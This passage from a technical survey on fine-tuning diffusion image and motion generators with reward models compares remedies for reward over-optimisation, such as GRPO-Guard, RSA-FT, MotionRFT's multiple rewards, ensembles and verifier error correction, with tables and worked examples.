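where $z$ is a standard normal variable. The ratio exceeds 1 only when $z$ exceeds $\delta/2$. If each of 10,000 values in the image shifts by 0.06, $\delta$ is 6, and the ratio exceeds 1 in about one sample out of 740. The final step adds the least noise, so $\delta$ is largest there, which fits the clipping at the low end. The calculation assumes that the shift is unrelated to the noise in the sample, which training violates to some extent.

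*GRPO-Guard* corrects the bias in the ratio, so the algorithm clips about equally often on both sides. Human evaluators compared 100 pairs of images for each of two tasks, objects and text, and clearly preferred GRPO-Guard's images for image quality and overall quality. On the text task, GRPO-Guard also learned faster than Flow-GRPO with a KL penalty and did better on separate measures of quality, including when both methods used the penalty.

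The new method also used a lower learning rate than the baseline on Stable Diffusion 3.5, 0.0001 compared with 0.0003. Part of its benefit may come from the generator changing more slowly, although the two rates are hard to compare because the correction also changes the size of the gradients.

Even when clipping works, it limits the change per batch, not the total change. The limit resets with each batch, so a generator can still move far towards outputs that the reward model overrates. For EasyTune, which has no probability ratio to clip, *MotionRFT* caps the length of each gradient at 1. This limits the size of a step but not its direction.

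### Steep slopes in the reward

Differentiable-reward tuning moves each output in the direction that raises its score fastest. In many neural networks, almost invisible changes to an image, called adversarial perturbations, can greatly alter the result, such as by making a classifier mistake one object for another. Kim and Sim argue in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* that reward hacking works the same way, because tuning finds small changes that raise the score without improving the image.

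They measure the sharpness of a reward by how far the score can fall within a small distance $\rho$ of an image:

$$S(y) = r(y) - \min_{\|\epsilon\|<\rho} r(y+\epsilon) \;\approx\; \rho\,\|\nabla_y r(y)\|$$

The approximation holds for small $\rho$, so sharpness is then just the steepness of the slope times the distance.

RSA-FT trains on a flattened reward, the lowest score among small changes to an image. Suppose one image scores 0.80 but a tiny change lowers its score to 0.60, while another scores 0.75 and never falls below 0.74 under similar changes. The second image gets the higher flattened reward, even though its ordinary reward is lower.

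In practice, RSA-FT takes one small step from the image in the direction that lowers the score fastest and uses the gradient at that point. To first order, this is the same as maximising $r(y) - \rho\,\|\nabla_y r(y)\|$, the score minus a penalty for steepness. RSA-FT also takes a similar step in the generator's weights, to favour weights whose score stays high when they change slightly. RSA-FT doesn't retrain the reward model, but the step in the weights requires generating the image again and making a second backward pass, which roughly doubles the computation per update.

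Kim and Sim tested the link between sharpness and quality by tuning Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the reward model HPSv2 and measuring both during the run. Quality fell as sharpness rose, with a correlation of −0.80 for PickScore and −0.67 for ImageReward. This does not show that sharpness caused the decline, because two quantities measured in a single run can correlate just because both drift during training.

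Adding RSA-FT to existing methods is a more direct test. The table shows results for Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older generator, and for two newer ones. AlignProp and DRTune are differentiable-reward methods, and HPSv2.1 is closely related to the reward used in tuning.

| Generator | Method | HPSv2.1 | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Untuned | 23.57 | 20.55 | −0.069 |
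| | AlignProp | 24.93 | 20.21 | 0.032 |
| | AlignProp with RSA-FT | 32.02 | 21.53 | 0.528 |
| SDXL | Untuned | 28.92 | 22.56 | 0.921 |
| | DRTune | 32.36 | 22.78 | 1.095 |
| | DRTune with RSA-FT | 33.74 | 22.94 | 1.208 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | Untuned | 30.48 | 22.40 | 1.123 |
| | DRTune | 31.31 | 22.33 | 1.162 |
| | DRTune with RSA-FT | 31.86 | 22.41 | 1.212 |

RSA-FT improves every score, including HPSv2.1, which is surprising if its main effect is to stop the generator from exploiting the reward. Plain AlignProp raised HPSv2.1 by only 1.36 points, compared with 8.45 with RSA-FT. The flattened reward seems to have helped the tuning make progress as well as keeping the generator from exploiting the reward. On Stable Diffusion 3, RSA-FT mostly undid the harm from tuning, since PickScore only returned to the untuned generator's level.

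In a study with 17 raters, images made with RSA-FT won 57% to 65% of comparisons on visual quality and 57% to 68% on fit to the prompt. Kim and Sim consider the study too small for firm conclusions.

Flattening removes narrow peaks in the score but doesn't correct broad errors. If a reward model generally gives dark images higher scores, making an image slightly lighter hardly changes its score, so dark images still score higher after flattening. The repeated foot lifts in over-tuned motions may also come from a broad error, because they are large, visible movements.

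### Slopes that miss part of the motion

*MotionRFT* gives evidence that two motion reward models can have correlated scores but nearly uncorrelated gradients. Some generators, such as HY-Motion, produce joint rotations, which software can convert to joint positions so that a reward model trained on positions can score them. Across a set of motions, these scores had a correlation of 0.588 with those of a reward model trained on rotations, but the gradients had a correlation of only 0.016. For HumanML3D's mixed features, the correlations were 0.899 for scores and 0.021 for gradients.

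The conversion explains the mismatch for rotations. Twisting a bone around its own axis does not move its ends, so a position-based reward gives the generator no gradient for twisting.

The rotation-based reward raised HY-Motion's top-1 R-Precision from 0.445 to 0.499, while the position-based reward raised it only to 0.458. The position-based reward also improved FID only about a quarter as much as the rotation-based one. Scoring motions in the generator's own format therefore removes one cause of weak guidance. A scorer for differentiable-reward tuning also needs a test of its slope, because good agreement on scores would not have revealed this problem.

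### Using more than one scorer

A generator that exploits one scorer may do badly on another. *MotionRFT* adds up four rewards:

$$R = R_{\text{meaning}} + 0.002\,R_{\text{preference}} + 0.002\,R_{\text{realism}} + R_{\text{similarity}}$$

The first reward measures how well the motion fits the text, the second predicts human preference, and the third comes from a classifier trained to distinguish recorded motions from generated ones. The fourth is the cosine similarity between the generated motion and the recorded motion for the same caption. It limits how far the generator moves from its original training data.

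The table compares MLD tuned with this combination to MLD tuned with EasyTune's single reward. Foot floating and jitter measure physical quality. Variety is the standard MultiModality score, which compares motions made from the same prompt.

| | R-Precision (top-1) | FID | Foot floating | Jitter | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded motions | 0.511 | 0.002 | 0.0781 | 0.0219 | – |
| Untuned MLD | 0.504 | 0.450 | 0.1941 | 0.0101 | 2.267 |
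| One reward | 0.568 | 0.194 | 0.1685 | 0.0127 | 1.501 |
| Four rewards | 0.577 | 0.137 | 0.1224 | 0.0085 | 1.476 |

Foot floating improves most with four rewards, which is good evidence that the motion is more realistic. The jitter result is less clear because recorded motions have the most jitter. Tan and colleagues treat the rise in jitter with one reward as a loss of quality and the fall with four as a gain, but compared with recorded motions, the single reward moved jitter in the right direction.

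Variety falls by about a third in both versions. Tan and colleagues say a drop is natural when motions match the text more closely. The similarity reward could also contribute, since it pulls every motion generated for a caption towards the same recording. A KL penalty would instead compare the generator with its whole original distribution, which includes many motions for each caption.

It is also unclear which change produced the gains. *MotionRFT* both replaced the scorer for meaning and trained on the noisy early denoising steps before the later ones, and it does not test the four rewards separately. The preference and realism rewards may have contributed little because their weights are so small.

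The realism classifier is weaker than its accuracy of 91.78% suggests. Its precision is 91.43% and its recall is 99.67%. If recordings are the positive class, as they are in training, these three figures imply that about 85% of the test motions were recordings and that the classifier recognised only about 47% of the generated ones. The version for joint positions would have recognised about 61%.

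Tan and colleagues also used a vision-language model to score how well rendered clips from HY-Motion matched their prompts. After fine-tuning, the overall score rose only from 53.98% to 54.42%, while top-1 R-Precision rose by 12%. Tuning on a retrieval-style reward may therefore improve retrieval-style measures more than it improves what viewers notice.

An ensemble uses several scorers for the same quality and averages them. Suppose each of $n$ scorers has errors with standard deviation $s$, and the errors of any two have a correlation of $c$. The variance of the average error is then

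$$s^2\Big(c + \frac{1-c}{n}\Big)$$

Averaging four scorers halves the typical error if their errors are independent, but reduces it by only 21% if the errors have a correlation of 0.5. At that correlation, no number of scorers can reduce it by more than 29%. Scorers trained on the same motions and captions are likely to share many errors, so training them on different data may help more than adding more scorers.

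Each extra reward model in an ensemble must score every output, and with a differentiable reward each one needs its own backward pass. *GRPO-Guard* mentions this added computation and cites Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), who conclude in their title that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

### Retraining the scorer during tuning

Developers can also retrain the reward model on the generator's new outputs. Over-optimisation happens because these outputs drift away from the examples the reward model was trained on, and retraining addresses that drift. Razin and colleagues found that reward models trained on the generator's own outputs ranked those outputs more accurately.

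Retraining a preference scorer requires people to compare new motions in every round, but retraining a realism classifier needs no human labels, because the source of each motion is already known. *MotionRFT* trains its classifier on motions from untuned generators and then keeps it fixed, so its training data lacks the flaws that first appear during tuning. Retraining would add those flaws to the data. As with generated negatives, though, the classifier might learn only to recognise the generator's style.

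### Correcting known error rates

When the reward is a right-or-wrong verdict and developers know how often the verifier makes each kind of mistake, they can correct each reward by subtracting the false-positive rate and dividing by $J$, the difference between the rates at which the verifier accepts correct and incorrect answers. With the rates of 80% and 10% from the mathematics test described earlier, an accepted answer receives a reward of 1.29 and a rejected answer receives −0.14.

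The correction restores the average reward that a perfect verifier would give, but dividing by $J$ also increases the noise in individual rewards, by a factor of 1.4 when $J$ is 0.7 and 5 when $J$ is 0.2. The tuning therefore needs more samples to benefit.

With GRPO, the correction can cancel out. If the error rates are the same for every output in a group, the correction subtracts one constant from each reward and divides by another, $J$, which leaves the advantages unchanged when $J$ is positive. For positive $J$, the correction therefore matters only if the rates vary within a group or the training algorithm does not divide by the group's standard deviation. If $J$ is negative, dividing by it reverses the signs of the advantages, which turns a harmful reward into a useful one.

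Estimating the rates requires outputs whose true quality is known. Suppose people check 200 correct and 200 incorrect outputs. If $J$ is about 0.7, the estimate has a margin of error of about 0.07. If the verifier accepts 55% of the correct outputs and 45% of the incorrect ones, $J$ is 0.1 and the margin is also about 0.1, so the estimate is barely enough to show whether the verifier is better than chance. The estimate is least reliable for the weakest verifiers, where it matters most. The rates can also change as the generator changes, so someone has to repeat the check.

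This correction does not help with mistakes that favour one kind of bad output, because it uses a single error rate for all wrong outputs. It also does not apply directly to EasyTune, whose reward is a continuous similarity score and whose updates depend on the slope of that reward.

### Choosing a remedy

Developers can combine these measures because they act at different points. None of the experiments in this section started from a run known to collapse within a few updates, like the one Cheng and colleagues studied, so the table's entries on collapse are inferences from how each remedy works.

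| Remedy | Helps most with | Leaves or worsens | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | Over-optimisation, and partly lost variety | Slows learning | Extra passes through the original generator |
| Early stopping | Over-optimisation, and recovery after a collapse | Slow learning, and variety already lost | Independent quality checks and saved checkpoints |
| Low-rank updates | No protection established | Over-optimisation still occurs | None; saves memory |
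| Corrected clipping | Over-optimisation, and perhaps collapse from oversized updates | Drift over many batches | New training settings |
| Flattened reward | Over-optimisation through steep slopes | Broad errors in the score | About twice the computation per update |
| Several scorers | Over-optimisation of a single score | Shared errors and lost variety | Training and running each scorer |
| Retrained scorer | Over-optimisation caused by unfamiliar outputs | Lost variety | New labels during tuning |
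| Corrected verdicts | Slow learning caused by random errors | Over-optimisation through repeated errors | Outputs of known quality |
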